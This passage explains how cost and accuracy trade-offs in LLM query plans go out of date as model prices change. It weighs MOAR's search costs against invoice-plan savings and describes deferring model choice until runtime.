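Estimates also go out of date. If the large model in the invoice example became as cheap as the small one, the small-model plan would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Liu and colleagues warned in 2024 that choices made then "might be obsolete tomorrow". All 29 of MOAR's most accurate plans replaced the default model, GPT-4o-mini, most often with GPT-5-nano, which didn't exist when Liu and colleagues wrote.

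Some comparisons between plans still hold when prices or models change. A plan that filters before drafting makes only some of the calls that a plan that drafts first makes, so it costs less whatever the prices and the model. Choosing between a small and a large model, or between separate and merged steps, requires new measurements whenever prices, models or the data change.

Those measurements also cost money. MOAR's searches cost between $16.70 and $188 per task. A $16.70 search could pay for itself in the first week if it improved on the draft-first plan, which costs $100 a run. The filter-first plan costs only $2 a run, so recovering the same $16.70 would take more than eight weekly runs, even if the new plan were free to run.

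A system can also postpone the choice until it has seen more of the data. *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution* (2026) describes a workflow that chooses its database and language-model steps during the run. An invoice plan could similarly count the overdue invoices after the filter before choosing a model for the drafts.
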